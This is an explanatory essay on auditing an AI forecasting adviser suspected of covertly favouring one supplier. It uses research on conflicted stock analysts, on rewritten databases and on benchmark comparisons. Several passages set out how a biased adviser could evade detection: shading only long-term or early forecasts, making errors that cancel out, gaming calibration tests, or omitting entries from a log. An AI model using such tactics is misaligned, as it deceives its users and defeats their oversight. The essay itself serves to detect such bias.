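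Analysts also choose which companies to write about. Michaely and Womack cite a 1997 paper by McNichols and O'Brien on this self-selection. If analysts stay silent about companies they dislike, the published ratings will be mostly favourable, even if each one is honest. The three sell recommendations on 391 companies suggest that silence was common. Self-selection could also widen the gap in returns, because outside analysts could pick the most promising offerings while underwriters had to cover their clients. But an underwriter's analyst who had to publish something could have said "hold", and the data include only eight such ratings from underwriters.

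Michaely and Womack could not separate these explanations with their own data, so they surveyed 31 investment professionals, of whom 26 replied. All 13 investment managers and 10 of the 13 investment bankers thought a conflict of interest explained the results better than selection did. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they reflected badly on their own industry. But this was a small opinion poll, and the respondents had probably read the same newspaper stories as everyone else.

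A cleverer test looks at how quickly analysts lower their ratings. A company has an innocent reason to hire a bank whose analyst admires it, but not to want an analyst who is slow to report bad news. *Bias in Affiliated Sell Side Analyst Recommendations* (Carapeto and Gietzmann, 2006) describes how O'Brien, McNichols and Lin used this test on American companies that issued shares between 1994 and 2001. They used a statistical model that estimates the chance that an analyst who has not yet downgraded a company will do so at a given time. They found that affiliated analysts were slower to downgrade and quicker to pass on good news.

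Carapeto and Gietzmann repeated the test in Britain, where listed companies keep a corporate broker, usually part of an investment bank, to advise them on dealing with the stock market. Researchers can observe this affiliation continuously, not only around a share offering. Affiliated analysts in Britain were also slower to downgrade and faster to upgrade. However, Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research*, looked at ratings after bad news in a broad sample of American companies and found little sign that close client relationships delayed downgrades. The test also cannot rule out anchoring, since an analyst who sincerely clings to an old opinion will be slow to downgrade too.

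If analysts' ratings are favourable because companies hire banks whose analysts already like them, then favourable ratings should help a bank win business. *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates* (Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, 2003) examined 16,625 American share and debt offerings and found that favourable ratings did not improve a bank's chances. That is evidence against this explanation, but it also casts some doubt on the conflict-of-interest theory, because banks have less reason to encourage favourable ratings that don't win business. A later version of the work found that optimistic ratings did help banks win a secondary role in offerings led by a commercial bank. Banks may also have believed that favourable ratings won business when they mostly didn't.

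In *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) measured the share of total revenue that each analyst's employer earned from investment banking. This share is the same whichever company the analyst is rating, so a company's choice of bank cannot explain a link between the share and the analyst's ratings. They matched data from 232 employers to more than 110,000 recommendations from 1994 to 2003. Analysts gave higher ratings when their employers depended more on investment banking, and also when they depended more on trading commissions, which rise when analysts persuade people to buy. Of the studies described here, this one gives the best reason to think that the money itself affected the ratings, though firms that rely on banking may attract naturally optimistic analysts, which could also explain the result.

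### What happened when the motive weakened

If an incentive causes a bias, weakening the incentive should reduce the bias. In April 2003, ten of the largest Wall Street firms agreed to pay a total of $1.4 billion to settle charges that they had published optimistic research to attract banking clients. Two more firms joined the settlement in 2004. The settlement required the firms to separate their analysts from their bankers, and new industry rules barred firms from rewarding analysts for banking business.

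The share-price bubble of the late 1990s had burst by then, so analysts would probably have become gloomier anyway. Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated analysts over the same years largely removes that effect. *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) reports that affiliated analysts' extra optimism fell substantially at the banks that regulators had sanctioned. At other banks, it was strong both before and after the settlement. Since the industry rules applied to both groups of banks, the difference probably came from the settlement's terms or the fear of a second penalty.

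This is useful evidence that incentives mattered, but it doesn't rule out selection as an explanation. The reforms also kept analysts out of the meetings where banks compete for clients, which gave companies less reason to choose a bank for its analyst's opinions. Both explanations therefore predict a smaller gap.

There is also an argument that the reforms were a mistake. Spindler (2004), in *Conflict or Credibility*, contends that conflicted research helped the capital markets in several ways:

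- Securities law made it risky for a company to publish good news about its own prospects. A bank that backed the company with favourable research was staking its reputation and risking lawsuits, so its support told investors something they could not easily learn otherwise.
- Banks often prefer a low offering price because the shares are easier to sell. A bank that had promised enthusiastic research was committed to seeking a higher price for its client.
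- Promises of research were one way for banks to compete for business.

Spindler's argument is mostly theoretical, but it draws on one of Michaely and Womack's results. They estimated that a recommendation from an outside firm was associated with an extra 30 percentage points of return over two years, while one from the underwriter was associated with no significant difference. Spindler takes this as consistent with underwriters having shared their good news at the time of the offering. But that would have done little to help investors who bought after the underwriter's recommendation, since those shares rose 2.7 percent within three days and on average trailed similar companies over the year.

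The settlement's remaining restrictions have now ended. The US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed in December 2025 to end them (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court approved the change. Cook, the head of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. He points out that FINRA's rules still forbid bankers to review draft research or influence analysts' pay, and that these rules cover more than 250 firms outside the settlement. If the firms that were under the settlement start to rate their clients more generously again, researchers will have another natural experiment.

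### Judging recommendations by their results

Forecasts of 30 percent can be compared with how often the events happen. A buy recommendation contains no number, so researchers compare how well different groups of recommendations turned out, which economists call an outcome test. The idea is that an adviser who favours certain companies will recommend them on weaker grounds, so those recommendations will do worse on average. In their questionnaire, Michaely and Womack described the question as whether underwriters applied the same "hurdle" to clients as to other companies.

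Average results for clients and non-clients can differ even when an analyst applies the same hurdle to both. Suppose an honest analyst recommends every share that she expects to beat the market by at least 5 percentage points. Three of her bank's clients qualify, and she expects them to beat the market by 6, 7 and 8 points, an average of 7. Three non-clients also qualify, at 6, 7 and 32 points, an average of 15. The clients' average is 8 points lower only because one outstanding company is not a client.

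The outcome test can also miss real bias. A dishonest analyst might lower the hurdle to zero for clients and recommend three of them, with expected gains of 1, 12 and 32 points. Their average is 15 points, the same as for the non-clients, so the test shows no bias.

The results of the weakest recommendations, those that only just qualified, reveal the hurdle, but a list of buy ratings does not show which ones these were. Comparing medians helps when one extreme result distorts an average, and in the 1990–91 data the medians pointed the same way as the averages. But medians, like averages, can differ even when analysts apply the same hurdle.

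The manufacturer can largely avoid this problem by making its AI adviser state an expected result for every option before recommending one. The auditor can then compare options with the same stated figure, or use the forecast-error regression. An adviser that lowers its hurdle for a favoured supplier must either recommend an option with a visibly worse figure or inflate the figure, and inflated figures will eventually show up as forecast errors.

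Another weakness of share returns as a measure of bias is that later returns reflect only the part investors failed to discount when the rating came out. Agrawal and Chen found that share prices rose less after upgrades from analysts with larger conflicts of interest, and fell more after their downgrades. Investors apparently gave less weight to these analysts' praise and more to their criticism. Over the following year, the shares' performance had no systematic relation to the size of the conflict. An auditor who looked only at those returns would have missed that the ratings were inflated.

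This may be why the two studies' findings on returns differ. Michaely and Womack looked at newly listed companies that few investors knew well, while Agrawal and Chen's sample covered companies of all kinds. Carapeto and Gietzmann cite Lin and McNichols, who studied established companies issuing more shares and found that investors who followed affiliated recommendations also did no worse. Affiliated analysts' better information may have made up for their bias there.

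Late deliveries are easier to interpret than stock prices, because no market adjusts them for the adviser's reputation. The manufacturer also needs an audit more than investors did. Investors could allow for analysts' conflicts of interest, which were public knowledge and were partly disclosed in research reports, but the manufacturer cannot allow for a loyalty that nobody has revealed.

Analysts also seem to have been careful about which forecasts they inflated. In a companion paper, Agrawal and Chen found that conflicts of interest influenced long-term growth projections but not short-term earnings forecasts, where the next quarterly report would have exposed any bias. An AI adviser that behaved this way would pass an audit of its short-term forecasts while distorting its five-year ones.

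### Outcomes that nobody observes

Every listed company has a public stock price, including the 191 in the 1990–91 sample that received no recommendation, so researchers can see what would have happened to an investor who ignored the analysts. With most other advice, the outcome can be seen only if somebody follows it. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and an employer never sees the work of a candidate it did not hire.

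An outcome audit is better at catching undeserved praise than undeserved criticism. In the supplier example, the adviser understates the favoured supplier's risk of late delivery. The manufacturer keeps ordering from that supplier, and its late shipments build up in the log as evidence against the adviser. Suppose the adviser instead harms a rival supplier by stating a risk of 40 percent when its honest estimate is 30. If the manufacturer moves the rival's orders elsewhere, the rival makes no deliveries and the log has no outcomes to check the forecast against.

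An unusually good record among a company's approved bids can be a sign of a partial boycott against it. Suppose the rival submits 40 bids, of which an honest adviser would approve 20 and a hostile adviser approves only the strongest eight. Those eight will probably turn out better than the bids the hostile adviser approves from other suppliers. The earlier caution about averages still applies, because the rival may simply have submitted some excellent bids.

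The most direct remedy is to ignore the advice occasionally, at random. If the manufacturer did this for 5 percent of 200 rejected orders, it would see 10 outcomes it would otherwise have missed. With a true risk of 30 percent, the standard error of the observed rate would be about 14 points, so detecting even a ten-point distortion would take years. Random orders can also be expensive, and in medicine or lending, ignoring advice at random may be unethical. Other buyers who still use the rival are a cheaper source of outcomes, if they order similar goods and will share their delivery records.

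Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If a manufacturer is told there is a 50 percent chance of late delivery, it may call the supplier every day until the goods arrive on time, which makes a good warning look like a false alarm. Similarly, analysts' buy recommendations pushed up share prices. The log should therefore record what the customer did after each piece of advice, so an auditor can compare cases where the customer responded in the same way.

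### Records that change afterwards

All these tests assume that the record shows what the adviser said at the time. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2008) showed that this assumption fails for one of the main sources of data on analysts. The I/B/E/S database, then owned by Thomson Financial, held hundreds of thousands of recommendations, and many studies relied on it, including Agrawal and Chen's. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston downloaded seven copies of it between 2000 and 2007. They compared each copy with the next over the period that both covered, where the entries should have been identical.

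Between 1.6 and 21.7 percent of the entries differed. The largest change was between the 2004 and 2005 copies, which differed in 97,579 of about 450,000 entries. Some ratings had changed, for example from "buy" to "hold". Other entries had disappeared or appeared for the first time, and some had lost the analyst's name.

Most of the causes were ordinary. Brokers use different words for their ratings, so Thomson kept a table that translated each broker's terms into a five-point scale. When a broker began to write "mkt. performer" instead of "market perform", a clerk might overwrite the old phrase in the table. The next time Thomson generated the database, the software could no longer translate the broker's old "market perform" ratings and left them out. One broker lost 1,716 ratings this way in September 2001, and they were missing until November 2002. The large drop in 2005 happened mainly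 because Thomson removed ratings from eight computer-driven research groups that it had included by mistake.

The changed ratings came instead from brokers switching scales. After the 2003 settlement, many moved from a four- or five-level scale to a three-level one, and some asked Thomson to convert their old ratings to match, which it did. These brokers may only have wanted tidy records, but they had in effect revised the record others would use to judge them.

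Bold ratings, meaning those at least one step away from the recent average for the same company, were more likely than others to need correction, so the errors did more than add random noise. This is a serious problem for an auditor, who is looking for unusual advice. The errors also altered research findings. In the 2004 copy, shares rose by an average of 2.30 percent in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02 percent for the same years in a corrected copy from 2007. In the 2002 copy, the tendency of good analysts to stay good appeared about a fifth stronger than it was.

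Thomson repaired the recommendations file after seeing these results, and it became more stable. Between the 2008 and 2015 versions, 0.25 percent of entries disappeared and 0.07 percent changed, but 4.38 percent were new. The separate file of earnings forecasts was less reliable. About 230,000 of the annual forecasts in the 2009 version were missing from the 2015 version, which added about 118,000 others for the same period. Analysts looked more accurate and less biased in the later version.

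A second source can reveal some of these problems. Michaely and Womack checked 107 of the companies they studied against another database and found only five recommendations that First Call had missed. But the same mistake may be copied into two databases, and most customers of an AI adviser will have only one log.

The manufacturer should save each answer verbatim when it arrives, along with the question, the time and the model version. Any conversion to a common scale should go in a separate file, so that a mistake in the conversion cannot erase the original. If a delivery date later proves wrong, the manufacturer should add the correction as a new entry and keep the old one.

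The manufacturer can make secret edits detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a piece of data, which changes if the data is altered. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one old forecast changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the manufacturer should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its accountant. If someone later edited an entry logged before a hash was sent, the recalculated hash would no longer match the accountant's copy.

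Hashing protects only what somebody has logged. If the AI vendor keeps the log and leaves out an embarrassing forecast from the start, every hash will still match. The customer should therefore record the answers itself as they arrive, before anyone knows which will turn out badly.

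## Comparing the adviser with an independent benchmark

Even with a tamper-proof log, the auditor has to wait for outcomes, and orders the manufacturer turned down will never have any. The auditor can avoid this problem by putting the same questions to a benchmark adviser, which can be an independent model, a statistical forecast or a person. The auditor then checks whether the benchmark's answers differ more from the AI adviser's when the question concerns the suspected supplier.

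### Subtracting twice

Write *f* for the adviser's forecast, *h* for the benchmark's and *y* for the outcome. The gap between the forecasts is

*g* = *h* − *f* = (*y* − *f*) − (*y* − *h*)

so it equals the adviser's forecast error minus the benchmark's. The outcome cancels, and with it the luck of whether a particular shipment was late. The method therefore works without outcomes, and it usually needs fewer records than a test that uses them.

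A gap proves little by itself, because the benchmark may be gloomier about everything. The auditor therefore subtracts again:

*D* = (average gap in the suspected context) − (average gap elsewhere)

Economists call this a difference in differences. Suppose the benchmark overstates every risk of lateness by two points. For other suppliers' shipments, the benchmark gives 32 percent and the adviser gives 30, a gap of two points. For the favoured supplier's shipments, the benchmark gives 37 percent and the adviser gives 30, a gap of seven. *D* is the difference between these gaps, five points, which equals the adviser's shading.

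In practice, the audit would go like this:

1. Before seeing any answers, the auditor names the suspected context and chooses the benchmark.
2. Whenever the manufacturer asks the adviser a question, its software sends the benchmark the same question with the same attached information. Neither receives the other's answer.
3. The auditor calculates the gap for every record and averages it separately for the supplier's shipments and for the rest.
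4. The auditor subtracts the second average from the first and compares the result with its standard error. To include controls, the auditor can run the earlier regression with the gap in place of the forecast error, *g* = *a* + *bT* + *cX* + *u*, where *b* estimates *D*.

The second step is easy to get wrong if the auditor queries the benchmark months later. Ye avoids this problem in a draft paper comparing human and machine forecasts in 47 stock markets. Each time an analyst issues an earnings forecast, a "machine analyst" produces its own using only information available by that date.

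This comparison can cover rejected bids and five-year forecasts, which tests against outcomes mostly miss. However, *D* measures only disagreement, so a benchmark that overstates one supplier's risk by five points produces the same *D* as an adviser that understates it by five points. The method also assumes that, without sabotage, the gap between adviser and benchmark would be the same in the suspected context as elsewhere, but it could differ for many innocent reasons.

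### A machine benchmark for stock analysts

In *Man versus Machine Learning* (2023), van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira built a benchmark for company earnings forecasts from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups by thresholds, such as whether last period's earnings per share exceeded five cents, and uses each group's average earnings as its prediction. Their forest had 2,000 trees, and its inputs included past earnings, share prices, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the national economy and the analysts' own forecasts.

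The study compared the model's earnings forecasts with analysts' forecasts from 1986 to 2019, using more than a million observations at each of five horizons. The table gives average earnings in dollars per share.

| Forecast horizon | Analysts | Model | Actual | Analysts' excess over actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.319 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.028 (10%) |
| Two quarters | 0.376 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.053 (16%) |
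| Three quarters | 0.413 | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.072 (21%) |
| One year | 1.320 | 1.194 | 1.167 | 0.154 (13%) |
| Two years | 1.771 | 1.384 | 1.387 | 0.384 (28%) |

Analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, and more so at longer ones. The model's average errors were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agrawal and Chen found that conflicts of interest inflated long-term projections but not short-term ones, which would fit this pattern. However, van Binsbergen and colleagues take no position on what caused the optimism.

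The last column can be calculated from just the analysts' forecasts and the actual earnings. The benchmark also provides an estimate of the bias for each company in each month, before the earnings are known. Van Binsbergen and colleagues divided the gap between the analysts' forecast and the model's by the share price, and sorted companies into five groups. Shares in the group with the least optimistic forecasts later returned 1.32 percent a month, while those in the most optimistic group lost 0.14 percent. After adjusting for five factors that commonly explain share returns, the difference was 1.54 percentage points a month, which is very large by the standards of the field. Companies with the most inflated forecasts also tended to issue more shares, so their managers may have known that investors were overpaying.

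Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute the result on returns to look-ahead bias, because the model had used information from after the forecast date. When they removed this information, the 1.54 points disappeared. They also found that simple linear models forecast earnings just as accurately. Their criticism does not affect the finding that analysts were optimistic on average, which comes from comparing forecasts directly with actual earnings.

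Look-ahead bias would be just as damaging in an audit. A benchmark that uses news of a port strike that was unavailable to the adviser will disagree sharply with an honest adviser about the affected shipments. If most of those shipments belong to one supplier, *D* will look like evidence of sabotage.

### Other ways a benchmark can mislead

A benchmark can forecast well without using information from the future. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes one built by Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma. They trained it on data from 1970 to 2005 and used it to make forecasts for 2005 to 2023, giving it only information that investors could have had at each point. Its forecasts of earnings growth were 63 percent more accurate than the median analyst's.

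That model departs from a human forecast only when doing so has recently improved accuracy. This rule is sensible for forecasting but risky for auditing, because the benchmark will initially follow a newly sabotaged adviser. The random forest has a similar problem, since analysts' forecasts were among its most important inputs. If a benchmark moves by one point for every five that the adviser moves, a five-point distortion produces a gap of only four points. An auditor should therefore keep the adviser's answers out of the benchmark, even if including them would make it more accurate.

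The comparison also depends on which model the auditor uses as the benchmark. *Expectations Matter*, a study of machine-learning earnings forecasts, found that 80 percent of the model versions it tested failed to beat analysts, though the best version consistently beat them. An auditor who tries many versions could find one that disagrees with the adviser about almost any supplier, so the auditor has to choose the version before seeing the results.

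Even an accurate benchmark can be biased. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2023) found that machine-learning forecasts of earnings had a 7 percent lower mean squared error than analysts' forecasts but failed standard efficiency tests about as badly. The two-year machine forecasts overreacted strongly, so earnings tended to fall below the forecast after an upward revision. Analysts' forecasts showed almost no such tendency at that horizon. An auditor who treated the machine forecasts as correct would have blamed the analysts for a difference caused by the machine's overreaction.

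Part of the explanation is a technique called regularisation, which deliberately makes a model respond less to noisy data. In a simplified form of their model, the forecaster multiplies a noisy signal by

*S* / (*S* + *N* + λ)

where *S* is the variance of what the forecaster wants to measure, *N* is the variance of the noise and λ is the extra caution. If *S* and *N* are equal, the weight without extra caution is 0.5. Setting λ to half of *S* lowers it to 0.4. This introduces some bias, but it can reduce the overall error when the forecaster has had little data to learn from. The extra caution pushes forecasts towards underreaction, while noise in the signal pushes them towards overreaction, and the balance depends on the context. Both people and machines overreacted more for young companies and for those that spent heavily on research, whose signals are probably noisier.

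For the manufacturer, this matters most with a supplier that has a short history. If 10 of the supplier's first 20 deliveries were late, a cautious statistical benchmark might forecast that 38 percent of future deliveries will be late, because it pulls the estimate towards the average for all suppliers. An adviser that knows the supplier has just replaced its haulier might honestly forecast 30 percent. Similarly, *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) found that an AI analyst beat most human analysts at predicting share returns, but people did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, such as with companies in financial distress. In such cases, a gap between the adviser and the benchmark may mean only that one is using information the other lacks.

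### What a second forecaster adds in theory

Another reason to compare advisers is theoretical. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass a calibration test by choosing each forecast partly at random, taking the record so far into account.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate the idea with a version of the mean-error test. The ignorant forecaster starts by saying 50 percent, then says 100 percent whenever their past forecasts add up to less than the number of events so far, and 0 percent whenever they add up to more. If the first shipment is late, the total is half a shipment too low, so the next forecast is 100 percent. The total stays half a shipment too low if the next shipment is also late, but becomes half a shipment too high if it is on time, and the forecaster then switches to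 0 percent. The total is never off by more than half a shipment, so after 100 shipments the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual rate, even though the forecasts are worthless.

Olszewski and Sandroni proved that this weakness affects a very wide class of tests. Suppose a test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made so far, and passes any forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can pass with a probability as close to 95 percent as they like, whatever the outcomes and however much data the test uses.

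Changing either of two assumptions can make effective testing possible. If the forecaster has to announce a complete theory in advance, including what they would predict after every possible sequence of outcomes, tests exist that they cannot fool, but almost nobody gives advice in that form. The tester can also stop requiring the test to work for every conceivable process. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester starts with beliefs about the process and accepts a small chance, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. A manufacturer usually has such beliefs, for example that lateness depends on the season and the route.

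Adding a second forecaster also changes the result. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, with any desired reliability, within a fixed number of periods. The test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and selects the forecaster with the larger product.

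In the supplier example, each late shipment multiplies the odds favoring the benchmark over the adviser by 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17, and each punctual one multiplies them by 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93. A typical year of 35 late and 65 punctual shipments multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Someone who began with even odds should now think the benchmark is nearly twice as likely as the adviser to be the more accurate of the two. This evidence is far too weak to support an accusation.

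The cross-calibration test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) groups records by both forecasts at once. If one forecaster says 40 percent and the other says 30 percent on the same occasions, the event cannot happen at both rates, so at least one of them must fail if the disagreement continues long enough. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, while one who does not know them fails except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. Comparative tests have attracted little further work, and *On comparison of expert* (2017) names only these two papers as exceptions.

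These theorems concern ignorant forecasters who want to seem informed. A saboteur is usually informed and wants to seem honest, so the results apply only in part. It could also pass the test with the ignorant forecaster's trick, but the trick determines the forecast on each occasion, and that may not be the forecast the sabotage requires, such as 30 percent for this supplier.

The adviser can still make errors that cancel out. Suppose it puts the chance of a late shipment at 30 percent for the supplier's large orders and 40 percent for its small ones, when the right figure for both is 35 percent. If the two kinds are equally common, the adviser's average error for that supplier is zero, and so is *D*. Cross-calibration can expose this because it puts the large and small orders in different groups. With the benchmark at 35 percent for both, about 35 percent of shipments will be late in each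 group, not the 30 or 40 percent the adviser forecast. But splitting the records this way leaves fewer in each group, and the test requires knowing which shipments were late.

The comparison that the theorems use to identify an informed forecaster also assumes that one of the two advisers knows the true probabilities, but in practice both will be somewhat wrong.

### Which benchmarks are available

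Until recently, a company that wanted an independent check on a strong AI forecaster would have had to hire people. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. These are points on Metaculus's own scoring scale, where zero means the teams did equally well, not percentage points of probability.

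Four of the ten human professionals finished ahead of every bot. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. An auditor would therefore do better to average a few strong models than all available models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, saying that language models have not matched superforecasters in a small sample of the company's client work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. An audit's benchmark only needs to be competent and independent, so it matters little which group is slightly ahead.

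This comparison already exists for some public questions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares expert and community forecasts with those of three AI forecasters and includes each AI's reasons. Nobody publishes forecasts of one manufacturer's deliveries, so the manufacturer would have to query a second model itself. It could also pay a person to forecast a random sample of shipments from the suspected supplier and the other suppliers.

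Two advisers can be equally accurate overall and still disagree sharply about one supplier, for honest or dishonest reasons.

### When the benchmark shares the bias

If the adviser understates the supplier's risk by five points and the benchmark understates it by three, *D* is only two points. If both understate it by five, *D* is zero and the audit finds nothing.

Two models from the same developer may not be independent. Someone who could plant a loyalty in one might well be able to plant it in the other, and Finke and Casper's results suggest that some companies' models share a bias in favour of their maker. Common training data can also give models the same bias without any sabotage. For example, a second model trained mostly on American news would probably have shared much of ChatGPT's optimism about Chinese shares.

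Advisers can also draw on the same sources when they answer. Good Judgment argues that an AI's forecasts will move whenever the market moves if they are anchored to market prices. Forecasts from two such models would agree even if the price were wrong. A supplier could exploit this by publishing articles praising its punctuality, which every model that searches the web might then retrieve.

Human benchmarks are not always independent either. Frank and colleagues studied how analysts' forecasts changed after free software made machine learning much easier to use, around 2013. The forecasts of 173 analysts with degrees in subjects such as statistics or computer science shifted sharply towards overreaction, while those of 685 analysts without such degrees changed only modestly. If the first group had adopted machine learning, as Frank and colleagues believe, their forecasts had become less independent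 of a machine benchmark. The problem would be worse if a professional forecaster privately consulted the adviser's own model.

The theory has the same difficulty. When no forecaster knows the truth, Feinberg and Stewart have to assume that the forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices, because otherwise the forecasters "could act as one and manipulate the test".

But it helps if the benchmark shares some of the adviser's honest biases. If all language models extrapolate too far from a supplier's recent run of punctual deliveries, comparing two of them cancels out that bias, while comparing one with a simple statistical forecast does not. An auditor can use both kinds of benchmark. If *D* is large against a rival company's model, a bias common to language models is unlikely to be the cause. If *D* is large only against the statistical forecast, the cause could be an honest bias that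 both models share or sabotage of both, and the auditor needs to investigate further.

### When honest advisers disagree

An independent benchmark, by contrast, may differ from the adviser in what it has learned. If one has learned more about Vietnamese ports and the other more about the steel industry, the gap between them will vary by supplier even when both are honest. Luck in individual shipments averages out over many records, but these differences do not, because they affect all the records about a supplier in the same direction.

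Suppose these honest gaps vary between suppliers with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the gap also varies by 10 points from one shipment to the next. With *n* shipments from the suspected supplier and a much larger number from others, the standard error of *D* is about

√(4² + 10²/*n*)

More records shrink the second term but don't change the first. The 4 and the 10 are illustrative, and an auditor would have to estimate both.

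| Supplier's shipments | Standard error ignoring honest gaps | Standard error including them | A five-point *D*, in full standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 points | 4.5 points | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.25 |

If honest gaps follow a bell curve, about one honest supplier comparison in ten would match or exceed the five-point gap in the same direction. *D* would have to reach about 8 points to be suspicious, no matter how many shipments are logged. An auditor who ignored honest disagreement would be practically certain of a bias after 100 shipments, because the five-point gap would then be five standard errors.

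The manufacturer can estimate the spread by calculating *D* for each of its other suppliers. If it has 20 suppliers and the suspected one ranks seventh, the comparison doesn't support the suspicion. Ranking first is stronger evidence, but an honest adviser would still put a supplier chosen in advance at the top one time in 20. This check assumes that most of the other forecasts are honest, because an adviser that favoured half a dozen suppliers would widen the spread and make each of them look ordinary.

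Using several benchmarks can narrow the spread. If the adviser and the benchmark contribute equally and independently to the 4-point spread, each accounts for about 2.8 points. Averaging many independent benchmarks removes their share but leaves the adviser's 2.8 points. A five-point gap is then about 1.8 standard errors, which is better evidence than a single benchmark gives but still not strong.

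A change in the gap over time can be stronger evidence, because a stable difference in knowledge between the adviser and the benchmark cancels out when the auditor compares the same supplier before and after a given date. Suppose the gap on this supplier was one point throughout the spring and jumped to six in the week the vendor updated the adviser, while the gaps on other suppliers stayed the same. A long-standing difference in knowledge cannot explain the jump, though new training data might. If the adviser has favoured the supplier since the log began, the auditor has no earlier period to compare.

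## Contradictions among an adviser's own outputs

An honest adviser's answers may differ from a benchmark because the two are based on different information. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the adviser's answers with one another. If the adviser gives a shipment a 30 percent chance of arriving late and a 60 percent chance of arriving on time, the auditor can tell before delivery that at least one figure is wrong. Such checks matter most when outcomes come late or never, as with five-year forecasts and rejected bids.

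### Revisions of the same forecast

Suppose the manufacturer asks about each shipment four, three, two and one weeks before it is due. Write *f*ₜ for the forecast in week *t* and *I*ₜ for everything the adviser knows by then. An efficient forecast satisfies

E[*f*ₜ | *I*ₜ₋₁] = *f*ₜ₋₁

because an adviser that expects to say 35 percent next week should already say 35 percent today. The revision, *f*ₜ − *f*ₜ₋₁, therefore averages zero whatever the adviser knew the week before. That knowledge includes the previous revision, so successive revisions should be uncorrelated.

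Real forecasters almost always fail this test. Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation. Forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again. Nordhaus and Durlauf's earlier *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984) studied about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus. It found that they absorbed news slowly, in a pattern that fits a dislike of large, sudden changes, without any intent to mislead.

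Language models show a similar pattern. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The study then regressed each change in belief on the belief before it, which should give a slope of zero. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. On forecasting questions it averaged 0.037, so a belief that started 10 points higher tended to rise by about 0.4 points more at each step. The models were revising beliefs as they reasoned, not responding to weeks of news, but the results show that a model can fail a revision test without anyone having sabotaged it.

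Correlated revisions are therefore weak evidence of sabotage. The average revision is more useful, though it can't reveal a constant bias. If the adviser takes five points off every forecast for the favoured supplier, its revisions are the same as an honest adviser's. But a careful saboteur might lower only the early forecasts, when the manufacturer can still find another supplier, and become honest as the delivery date approaches. The forecasts would then rise from 30 percent to 35 on average.

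That drift can be much easier to detect than the errors themselves. If weekly revisions typically have a standard deviation of four points, the total of three uncorrelated revisions has a standard deviation of about seven. Over 100 independent shipments, the standard error of the average three-revision total is 0.7 points, so a five-point drift is about seven standard errors from zero. The same shading was only about one standard error in the test against outcomes, because a yes/no outcome is much noisier than a change in a forecast. The conflicted analysts in Agrawal and Chen's work, who inflated only their long-term projections, might leave this kind of drift.

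Each shipment supplies only three revisions, so the auditor has to combine revisions from many shipments. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) showed that pooling revisions across events makes Nordhaus's test more powerful when each event has only a few forecasts. The standard errors again have to allow for shocks, such as port strikes, that affect many shipments at once.

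The same paper considers forecasters who mind errors in one direction more than the other, and whose uncertainty changes over time. Their forecasts can drift even if they are honest, because they shade their estimates less as the outcome becomes clear and the risk moves from middling to very high or very low. Forecasts also drift when forecasters absorb news slowly and most of the year's news about a supplier was bad. The auditor should therefore compare the supplier's average revision with those for other suppliers that had similar risks and similar news.

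### How far beliefs should move

Another test uses the size of the revisions. An adviser that keeps revising its forecasts should, on average, be learning something. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) makes this precise for yes/no events. It measures movement as the sum of squared revisions to the forecast probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

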